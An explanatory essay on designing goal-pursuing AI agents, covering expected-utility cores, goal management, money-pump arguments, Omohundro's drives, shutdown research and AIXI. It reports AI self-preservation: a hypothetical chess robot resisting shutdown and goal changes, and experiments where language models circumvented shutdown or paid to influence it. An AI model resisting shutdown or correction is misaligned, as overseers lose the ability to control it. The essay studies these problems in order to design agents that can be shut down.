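# Expected-utility core or cognitive architecture: how to design an AI system that pursues goals

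## What the two designs are, and how to tell which part is in control

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Warehouse robots and language models that book flights are both agents. Designers disagree about how an agent should decide what to do next. Some start from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and build a system that scores its options and carries out the one with the highest score. Others start from the processes by which a mind adopts a goal, sticks with it and eventually drops it, and they use scoring as one tool among several. The choice affects what to expect of the finished system, including what it does when someone tries to change its orders.

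### The terms

The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where the sum runs over the possible states s of the world, P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s holds. Suppose rain has a 0.3 chance, a soaking counts as −10, and carrying an umbrella counts as −1 whatever the weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × −10 = −3, and taking it has an expected utility of −1, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes it.

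A *decision-theory core* is a central component that scores options by expected utility and has the system carry out the top-scoring one. A navigation app that reroutes as soon as it predicts an earlier arrival by another road works roughly like this, if the driver follows its directions.

A *cognitive architecture* is the fixed set of parts that make up a mind (memory, perception, learning, goal handling, action choice) and the way they interact. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, uses the term for companies and governments as well as AIs. He also describes a pure reward maximiser as an architecture. It observes its environment, uses a predictive model to score every action it might take, and performs one of those with the highest score. So a system with an expected-utility core also has an architecture, as every system does, and the dispute is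 over whether the scoring should control that architecture.

*Goal management* covers the processes that form, rank, commit to, revise and drop goals. A person does most of this when they decide to cook dinner, ignore a text about a film, and give up when the oven breaks. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes a research field devoted to agents that deliberate on and select their own objectives, and notes that governments do this routinely. For example, the United States had a stated objective of peace with the Axis powers until December 7, 1941. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) implements the whole sequence in a simulated rescue boat. The boat's program formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into a plan, commits to the plan and monitors the result. When something goes wrong, it can repair the plan, look for another, postpone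 the goal or formulate a new one. It drops a goal that has been achieved or has become unachievable.

### A robot with two jobs

A delivery robot has two jobs on offer. Job A has a 0.9 chance of success and is worth 10, so its expected utility is 9. Job B has a 0.5 chance and is worth 16, so its expected utility is 8. The robot sets off on A. Partway there, the customer for B raises the offer. B is now worth 20, so its expected utility is 10. We'll assume for now that turning round takes no extra time or energy and that the robot's progress hasn't improved its odds on A.

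A robot whose core rescores its options at every step turns round, because the other option scores 10 and A scores 9. If the robot instead has a goal manager that has committed to A, it finishes A unless its rule for reconsidering fires.

The robot's behaviour depends heavily on that rule, and designers have written quite different versions of it. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* defines the programming language GOAL with "blind commitment" as its default, which means that an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved that goal. Under this rule the robot finishes A whether B is worth 20 or 2,000. It also keeps trying after the delivery address has burnt down, unless a separate drop action clears the goal. The boat that Rizzo and colleagues built keeps its goals in a stack and selects again only when it has finished its current goal or a new goal has just arrived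 on top of the stack. If the delivery robot worked this way, with B already in the stack beneath A, the rise in B's value wouldn't trigger a new selection, since B isn't new. But a newly formulated job C would go on top and displace A, however little C was worth.

Both robots act reasonably. The committed robot gives up 1 unit of expected utility by finishing A. If the customer dithers and B's value flips between 16 and 20 every minute, the rescoring robot drives back and forth and delivers nothing. A better core would include the drive in its calculation. If it subtracts 1.5 for turning round, B falls from 10 to 8.5, so this robot finishes A as well. An observer would then see both robots do the same thing.

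### The case for each design

The argument for putting expected utility at the centre, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises it, is that whatever you care about, you do best by giving things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected sum. The usual support is that an agent that chooses in any other way will accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer with nothing in return (a "money pump"). An expected-utility core also puts the system's priorities in one place, where a designer can at least find them.

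Some defenders go further and hold that competent choice consists of expected utility, however the system making the choice is built. In a transcribed conversation with Ngo, a fellow AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky says he sees expected utility wherever something attaches relative weights to paths through time, even if nobody is thinking about numbers. Ngo doubts that such abstractions carry over so well, because he thinks the messiness of the real world predictably makes them less applicable. Yudkowsky replies that good abstractions still apply, with some mess around them.

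The case for a cognitive architecture rests on the premise that an agent's goals change as it operates. *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, starts from the observation that agents adopt and drop goals as they deal with others and as their own motivations shift. In *La VIDA*, Addison argues that an agent that runs for long enough in uncertain surroundings will meet situations its designers never planned for, some of which will invalidate its goals and leave it little guidance about what to pursue instead. She proposes a motivation system that helps to set new goals. A utility function that covered every contingency would make this system unnecessary, but someone would have to write that function. Constantly rescoring every option also takes computation, which a system that commits to a goal can use to pursue it.

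### Three claims that people run together

"Advanced AI will maximise expected utility" can mean that a good agent's behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, that the agent computes expected utility, or that designers should build that computation into the agent. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

That behaviour *fits* expected-utility maximisation is the easiest claim to establish, but on its own it is nearly empty, because some utility function can always be found to fit the behaviour. Even the robot that doggedly finishes A, which looks like a counterexample, fits if its utility function adds a bonus of 2 for completing a job already begun. A then scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which beats 10. The robot is an *as-if maximiser*, a system whose behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility whether or not it computes any utilities.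 AI Impacts reports the objection that a creature just twitching around also fits some utility function. The claim yields predictions only if somebody specifies in advance which utility functions are allowed.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) fix a utility function and measure how well it predicts what a system does. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese placed at random to the left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. They assume the mouse wants the cheese and adjust its assumed competence until they predict its moves as accurately as possible. They then subtract the accuracy of a random guess from the accuracy of those predictions. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and a mouse that moves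 at random scores 0.

All these figures depend only on where the mouse goes. A clockwork mouse with the rule "cheese on the left, go left" would also score 0.69, though it computes no utilities. Good behaviour therefore doesn't show whether an agent computes expected utility, because that depends on how the agent works inside.

The claim that designers should *build in* an expected-utility core is an engineering recommendation, and a person can hold either of the other views without accepting it. You could think that capable systems all end up looking like maximisers and still leave the core out, because exact scoring is too slow or because you dislike what the core would do. You could also build in a core, feed it a crude model of the world, and get behaviour that fits no sensible utility function. Holtman takes a position in between, keeping reward maximisation as one building block and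 adding others unrelated to it. Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo are about what competent minds do, but critics often misread them as a recommendation to program a utility function.

### Testing for the controlling part

Two robots can do the same thing for different reasons, so watching them isn't enough to tell which part is in control. The test is to change one part and hold the rest fixed. If this changes what the system pursues, that part is the *controlling part*. For the delivery robot, the two candidates are the utilities and the commitment rule.

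The table adds a mixed design, a robot that reconsiders only when another job beats the current one by more than 2. Each row starts with the robot already on its way to A, and there is again no penalty for turning round.

| What the experimenter does | Core that rescores at each step | Blind commitment to A | Reconsiders at a gap above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets B's value at 20 (B scores 10) | Switches to B | Finishes A | Finishes A |
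| Sets B's value at 17 (B scores 8.5) | Finishes A | Finishes A | Finishes A |
| Sets B's value at 24 (B scores 12) | Switches to B | Finishes A | Switches to B |
| Keeps B at 20, sets the rule to "reconsider whenever another job scores higher" | Switches to B, as before | Switches to B | Switches to B |

Only the utilities make a difference in the rescoring robot, and only the rule does in the blindly committed one. In the mixed robot, which one is in control depends on the gap. The utilities have no effect while the gap is 2 or less, and they take over when it is larger. Real systems are often mixed in this way. *Can you do this?* (2020) describes a robot architecture called DIARC with a component that tracks each goal as pending, active, suspended, cancelled, satisfied or failed. This is goal management, but the component uses priority calculations that include utility and cost to decide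 which goals to pursue.

The timing of the change matters too. The blindly committed robot may well have compared 9 with 8 when it first picked A. If B's utility rises to 20 before the robot leaves the depot, it picks B. So its utilities control which goal it adopts, and its rule controls how long it keeps that goal.

The test also has to be stricter than the standard definition of causal dependence. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021), one variable depends on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the remaining variables. By that definition, even the blindly committed robot's route depends on B's value, because under one setting of the rule (the one in the last row) B's value alone determines the route. Nearly every part of nearly every design would pass. The test should instead vary one part while the other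 parts are set as they are when the system actually runs.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) draws another distinction needed for systems that learn, between changing a mechanism (the way one variable depends on others) and changing a single event. Its example is again a mouse, which can adapt if the experimenter changes the set-up across all time steps, but not if the change comes in one episode after learning has settled. Suppose the delivery robot learned its habits from past pay. Doubling the pay for B on one afternoon might do nothing, while doubling it for a month might turn the robot into a B specialist. Someone who ran only the afternoon test would conclude that pay doesn't affect the robot's behavior.

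People have been through something close to both interventions. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 volunteers fill a net with octopus, crab or fish. A net could hold only one kind, switching meant emptying it, and only a full net earned a reward. The amounts on offer drifted and sometimes jumped, so abandoning a catch was often the right choice. Compared with a near-optimal model that simulated future offers, people stuck with their catch too long, and more so as the net filled. Better alternatives lost influence over their choices faster than bad news about the current catch did. The researchers then gave the task to 26 patients with brain damage. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was associated with weaker commitment and *better* results. The group was small and the injuries were not randomly assigned,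 but the damage appears to have altered behaviour by changing the commitment machinery while the payoffs stayed the same.

Fear of losing progress can't be the whole explanation. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, ran a card game that let players keep their partial sets when they switched. Players still favoured the set with the most progress over the one that was currently easiest to complete, and they did so more than an optimal player would.

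### Where the designs predict different things

A *final goal* is one the agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it wants because it serves another goal. Both designs let the agent adopt and drop instrumental goals. They differ on six other questions.

1. **Do final goals stay fixed?** With a core, they should. Offer the robot an update that would make it care only about B-type parcels. It scores the update by its present utilities, sees a future with fewer A deliveries, and declines. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, set out this reasoning and are not entirely convinced that it would survive a real implementation. A human-like motivation system should drift, because things that predict reward become rewarding themselves. That is how people come to pursue money, or learn to like mushrooms.

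2. **How does the system interpret a goal as it learns?** Suppose "delivered" means, in the code, that the parcel is within a metre of the address. A core gives full marks to a parcel on the roof, and knowing perfectly well that the customer can't reach it changes nothing. Herd and colleagues argue that spreading value over many related goals gives some protection here, much as a Christian who loses the faith may go on helping the poor. The catch is that this same spreading is what makes goals drift, so a cure for one problem aggravates the other.

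3. **When does it drop a plan?** A core drops a plan when another option scores higher, with any switching costs counted. A goal manager drops it when the rule fires, which may be much later or, with a jumpy rule, sooner.

4. **Does it stop at "enough"?** Say the robot has delivered A and is 99% sure of it. Its expected utility is 9.9, and a free trip back to check on the parcel could push that closer to 10, so a core goes back. Only a cost on checking stops it. A goal manager of the GOAL type removes the goal once the agent believes it has succeeded, and that is the end of the matter.

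5. **Does it resist correction?** If the operator cancels A and offers nothing else, the robot gets 0. If "switch off the radio" is among its options and preserves the 9, a core picks that, unless its designers wrote the utilities so that obeying a cancellation scores at least as well. In the system of De Giacomo and colleagues, dropping a goal is a basic operation: the goal comes off the list and the system works out a new strategy for the rest. Nothing weighs the request against the goal's value. This is only as reassuring as the answer to who can call the operation, and a blindly committed agent with no such operation would be as stubborn as any maximiser.

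6. **How does it fail when computation runs short?** A core has to trim its list of options or coarsen its model, and then it carries out whatever comes top of a bad ranking. A goal manager tends to fail by persisting with a stale plan. The goal-management side likes to claim an advantage in cost, and Herd and colleagues do note that predicting outcomes in full takes vastly more computation than relying on learned associations, which is probably why humans do it for only some decisions. But managing goals properly is not cheap either. The system of De Giacomo and colleagues guarantees that all its current goals remain jointly achievable whatever the environment does, and they prove that the worst-case cost of this grows doubly exponentially with the size of the goals, that is, like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

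## The argument that agents without expected utility can be exploited

The usual argument for an expected-utility core is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a trader a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it pays a cent to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It again has an apple but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

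Each of these preferences is fine by itself, but it is impossible to assign numbers to the three fruits so that apples score higher than bananas, bananas higher than cherries, and cherries higher than apples. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the same example with pizza toppings and calls the agent's behaviour a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the apple) does strictly better by the agent's own standards. An agent can also lose without a trader. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who wastes time and energy driving in circles.

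To avoid being exploited, an agent needs consistent rates of exchange as well as a consistent ranking. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with. To avoid this loss, she has to trade as if each fruit had a fixed relative value, and those values are a first step towards a utility function.

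### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences fit expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Below, pX + (1 − p)Z means a chance p of X and otherwise Z, where p is neither 0 nor 1. The axioms, in their usual modern form, are:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
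- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z is.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and some other mixture is bad enough to lose to it.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If they break even one, no such function exists. Mathematicians call this result a representation theorem. The utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them all or adding a million to each changes none of the agent's choices.

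This theorem doesn't involve trades or losses, so turning it into a prediction about AI requires a separate argument that violating each axiom makes an agent worse off. The fruit example gives such an argument for transitivity.

To argue for the independence axiom, Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with a coin flip added. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get the option you chose. In terms of expected utility, the first preference means that U($1m) > 0.9 U($5m) + 0.1 U($0). Halving both sides and adding 0.5 U($0) shows that the 50% chance of $1 million must also have the higher expected utility, which contradicts the second preference.

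Someone with these preferences can be exploited with a switch that selects the prize and starts on the certain million. Before the coin lands, they are comparing a 50% chance with a 45% chance, so they pay a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up tails, they are comparing a certainty with a 90% chance, so they pay another cent to move it back. Whichever way the coin lands, they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

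Continuity is harder to defend in this way, though it is a much smaller problem than completeness. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) considers an agent that will not accept any risk of some dreaded outcome, however small. It pays a penny to remove a 10% risk, and would pay the same penny to remove a risk of one in a trillion. That looks odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering, and he doubts that cheats would find it easy to exploit. He suggests that people could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and stop looking for a money pump to justify it.

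### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro, an AI researcher, wanted an argument that would apply even to machines nobody had designed to be rational. An AI that evolved in some complicated way need not obey a list of axioms, but he argued that it would lose something by breaking them. He called a weakness in an agent's preferences a *vulnerability* if it makes the agent use up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit from the agent's point of view.

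Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals regularly encounter. A self-improving AI could examine its own design and repair faults before anyone exploited them. Omohundro concludes that self-improvement would turn any AI, whether it began as a neural network or a theorem prover, into a "rational economic agent", which maximises expected utility.

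Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, also predicts that an agent that modifies itself will write out its utility function explicitly and guard it. He argues that the agent will realise its later versions will modify themselves too, so it needs to make its present goals clear if those changes are to serve them. If he is right, the system would install its own decision-theory core. But the representation theorem does not support this prediction. An agent can satisfy all four axioms with its priorities scattered through thousands of rules, and whether it would gain by collecting them in one place is an engineering question.

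Omohundro derives several "drives" from this picture. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defines them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His 2007 talk lists efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition of resources, and creativity. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it tries to stay on. More matter and energy would help it play more chess, so it tries to get them, regardless of whom it hurts. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it would also resist anyone who tried to give it the added goal of playing checkers, since it would then play less chess.

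He allows for some exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might agree to change some of its goals if the alternative was destruction. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the self-protection argument, but that some very smart adults argue against it vociferously. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes one of the better objections, which is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves and positions its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search those moves more deeply, but it can't find "disable the off switch" because that isn't a chess move.

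This is correct about ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring for a robot that predicts what will happen to its own body, since a world model that includes the robot may well include its off switch. Designers can therefore work against the self-protection drive by limiting what the system models and which actions it considers.

Having several goals complicates the inference too. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent might want both to play chess and to respect people's wishes. If someone has asked it to shut down, staying on helps with the first goal but conflicts with the second. You can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how much weight it gives to each.

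### Any behaviour maximises something

The earlier objection that even a twitching creature maximises some utility function comes from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018), which shows how to construct the function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then U(h, a) is 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour scores less. Utility can also be assigned to whole histories, with 1 for the history that occurs and 0 for all others.

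The recipe works even for the fruit agent, as Bales shows by attaching times to the outcomes. If the agent values a cherry at step one, a banana at step two and an apple at step three, then it bought exactly the sequence it wanted, and three cents may have been a good price. So we can't predict from the theorem alone what an AI will do or whether it has an expected-utility core.

Shah adds that Omohundro's drives follow from Omohundro's opening assumption that an AI has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Shah expects an AI to pursue goals most of the time if it maximises a utility function represented explicitly inside it, because such a function has to be fairly simple. On his view, the drives are a reason to worry about systems with a built-in utility function, but much weaker evidence that other systems will behave the same way.

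Yudkowsky's essay already concedes part of this. He says the argument doesn't determine what anyone should want and is only about how behaviour looks from outside. His example is a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows. The administrator must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, but he may never think of a number. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, then a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as a price of $590,000.

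AI Impacts replied to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour. The fruit agent shows how this could work. If it cares about fruit and money, getting rid of the cycle would serve it better by its own standards, and it would then pursue both more effectively. It has no comparable reason to start wanting some arbitrary sequence of twitches. The reply therefore applies only to agents that already care about outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this limit, saying that there could presumably be entities with no preferences for their choices to thwart, and that the force wouldn't act on them.

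Bales suggests narrowing down which utility functions an AI is likely to have by looking at current training methods, or by arguing that simple functions are more likely. A function that gives 1 point for every chess game won, with no limit on when or where, would plausibly lead to Omohundro's drives. But the original argument was attractive because it seemed to yield predictions from almost no assumptions, and this version needs more of them.

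Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, fill the gap with an assumption about training. They suppose that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that fit what it did in training, and is then placed in a completely new situation. Being off gives its reward once, while some other states give theirs each time the agent returns to them. Suppose being off gives a reward of 10, and another state gives 3 per visit and allows the equivalent of two visits. Shutting down then yields 10, and staying on yields 6. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down yields 3 and staying on yields 20. The new function fits the training equally well, since neither state came up there. If there are n such states, every reward function that makes shutting down better has n counterparts that make staying on better, so staying on is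 better under at least n/(n + 1) of the functions. With nine such states, that is 90%.

The mathematics is fine, but the assumption is hard to believe. Thorstad asks you to imagine finding an unattended albino snake for the first time. You have learned not to steal, so you leave it alone. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make an agent any less likely to steal an albino one. Thorstad cites research indicating that today's models apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly.

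Thorstad also discusses some direct evidence about self-preservation, from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

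This looks like Omohundro's chess robot, but it could also be confusion about which instruction takes priority. When a team at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although that should have made a model that was protecting itself resist more.

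### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges an earlier step in the argument. He finds that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must either fit expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bookmaker offers bets that guarantee a loss, constrain only the agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro (2007) overlooks completeness in his derivation.

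Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent offered two things has to do something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, and if you add a dollar to one pot, they will take that one. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be unable to decide, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out gaps, and an agent with gaps can't assign each of these options a number that settles all its choices.

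Such an agent looks exploitable. It prefers the egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but can't compare either with the album (B). If it starts with A+, it may accept a trade for B. It may then trade B for A, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had done nothing.

Unlike the fruit agent, this one never had to trade. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps the album. This is no sacrifice, because it didn't prefer A to B. Thornley shows that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. He also shows that the agent never has to act against its preferences to follow the policy, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

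The policy works by remembering past choices. If offered A in exchange for B, an agent with no history may accept or refuse, but one that has previously turned down A+ will refuse. The delivery robot's commitment rule similarly let an earlier decision limit a later one. This matters for the choice of design because a small piece of goal management can prevent exploitation, a job that supposedly required expected utility.

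Gustafsson (2022), a philosopher whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms, objected in the comments on Thornley's post. When the agent is holding the album and someone offers it the egg, the egg plus a dollar is no longer available, and Gustafsson asked why the agent should still care about it. He also argued that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent with complete preferences avoids them too. Thornley answered that he was discussing what advanced AIs will do, while Gustafsson was discussing what rationality requires. I think Thornley's argument is stronger for predicting what AIs will do. If complete preferences and a simple policy each prevent the loss, then knowing that an AI avoids the loss doesn't tell you which it has.

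Other critics in the thread were less interested in rationality than in whether anyone could build a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter replied that complete preferences are less realistic, since working out a consistent answer to every possible comparison would take enormous effort. A further worry is that an agent that runs for years will turn down so many options that the policy determines more and more of its choices, and it might end up behaving much like an agent with complete preferences.

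Thornley's claim that an agent with gaps can't fit expected utility is compatible with Shah's claim that everything does, because the two count different things as outcomes. No utility function reproduces the agent's choices if the only outcomes are A+, A and B, but one does if "A after turning down A+" counts as a different outcome from "A". Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is only to model behaviour.

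### Agents trained not to care how long they run

Thornley's interest in preferential gaps comes from a theorem he published in 2024 about agents that can influence their own off switch. The theorem assumes some fairly standard conditions, and that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the switch as such. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the switch, and an agent that expects to do better when off will press it itself. An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but adding a dollar to either option would end its indifference. A preferential gap can survive a small change like that.

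Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers winning three games to winning two if both runs last an hour, but has no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour one. He proves that this condition, together with some others, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property does its best for each possible length and ignores how its choices affect how likely each length is.

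Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, began with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Their reward function pays less when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to vary them at random. They scored the agents on two measures:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), summed over the possible lengths l. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47.
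- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The agents learned to do well on both. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained larger neural networks on the grids. They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that, on tasks held back from training, the grid agents scored about 0.75 on both measures and the language models scored 1.00. The grid agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

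A harder test was to let the language models pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred, which they had not seen in training:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row is impressive, but the first is less so because you would not want to rely on a system that interferes with its own shutdown 30% of the time. The models are also small and have little ability to plan, so the results are weak evidence about how a much more capable agent would behave.

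Thorstad thinks the method gives up too much reward. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin, and pressing a button gives the agent a longer game with 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins. The neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. Thorstad compares this to the reasoning of a tax dodger who thinks he'll be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

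But this drawback is hard to separate from the method's purpose. An indifferent agent would switch to the longer game for one extra coin, so an agent that ignores 99 extra coins has a real gap in its preferences. If you want an agent that doesn't fight for more time, you have to accept that it will sometimes pass up time it could have used well. Thorstad's alternative is an agent that cares about what people want and treats a shutdown request as evidence that something is wrong. It would give up less, but you would have to trust that it had learned to care about what people want.

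### What it costs to be exploitable

Even if an AI can be money-pumped, it might not fix the problem. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies, and that majority voting can produce the same cycle as in the fruit example. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other advantages.

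An AI with cyclic preferences usually loses something only if events present the right choices in the right order, or if someone knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it, and owns the goods to trade. Such a person may have easier ways to exploit the AI, such as giving it false information, as fraudsters do, or knowing more than it does, as some investors do. Satisfying the axioms protects against neither, so a developer with a month to spend might protect the AI better by teaching it about financial markets.

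Removing the inconsistencies creates other problems. Calculating expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and an agent that only behaved as if it had done the calculation would have to solve the same problem. Cruder models and approximations make it manageable but lose detail or accuracy. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A also faces a problem when it designs its own successor. If it breaks the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

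Bales thinks a more modest claim still holds, which is that development will push AIs towards behaviour that fits expected utility, particularly in situations that come up often and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that trades all day against clever opponents will probably lose its cyclic preferences fairly quickly, but it might keep very strange preferences about things nobody offers it.

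That pressure is on behaviour, so designers can choose how to relieve it. To fix the fruit agent, they could delete one of its three preferences or give it a core that scores each fruit. They could also leave its preferences alone and add Thornley's rule. The agent would then swap its apple for a cherry but refuse the banana, because a banana is worse than the apple it gave up. It would have to ignore its preference for bananas over cherries, but it would have spent only one cent and would have a fruit it prefers to the apple.

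## AIXI, and a reward maximiser with a legal filter

An expected-utility core is easiest to study on its own. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI cannot be built, because no computer could carry out its calculation exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case because it has unlimited computing power, perfect memory and no other parts to restrain it.

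AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, and the world returns an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which is a number. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about the world and tries to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of m steps. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing the action at step k in one line:

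aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what each one ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The line is easiest to read from the right:

- U is a universal computer, one that can run any program (it doesn't stand for utility here). Each program q is a complete candidate for how the world works. Given AIXI's actions, it produces observations and rewards.
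- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. The sum leaves out any program that would have produced something different from what AIXI has already seen, and this is the only way AIXI learns.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from the present step to the end of AIXI's life.
- The alternating max and Σ work backwards from the last step. Each Σ averages over what the world might return, and each max assumes that AIXI will take its best action. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it expects the opponent's best reply where AIXI expects an average one.

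### A world with two programs

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, and that it has one step left. It can go left or right.

| | Weight | Share of the total weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit program | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5-bit program | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

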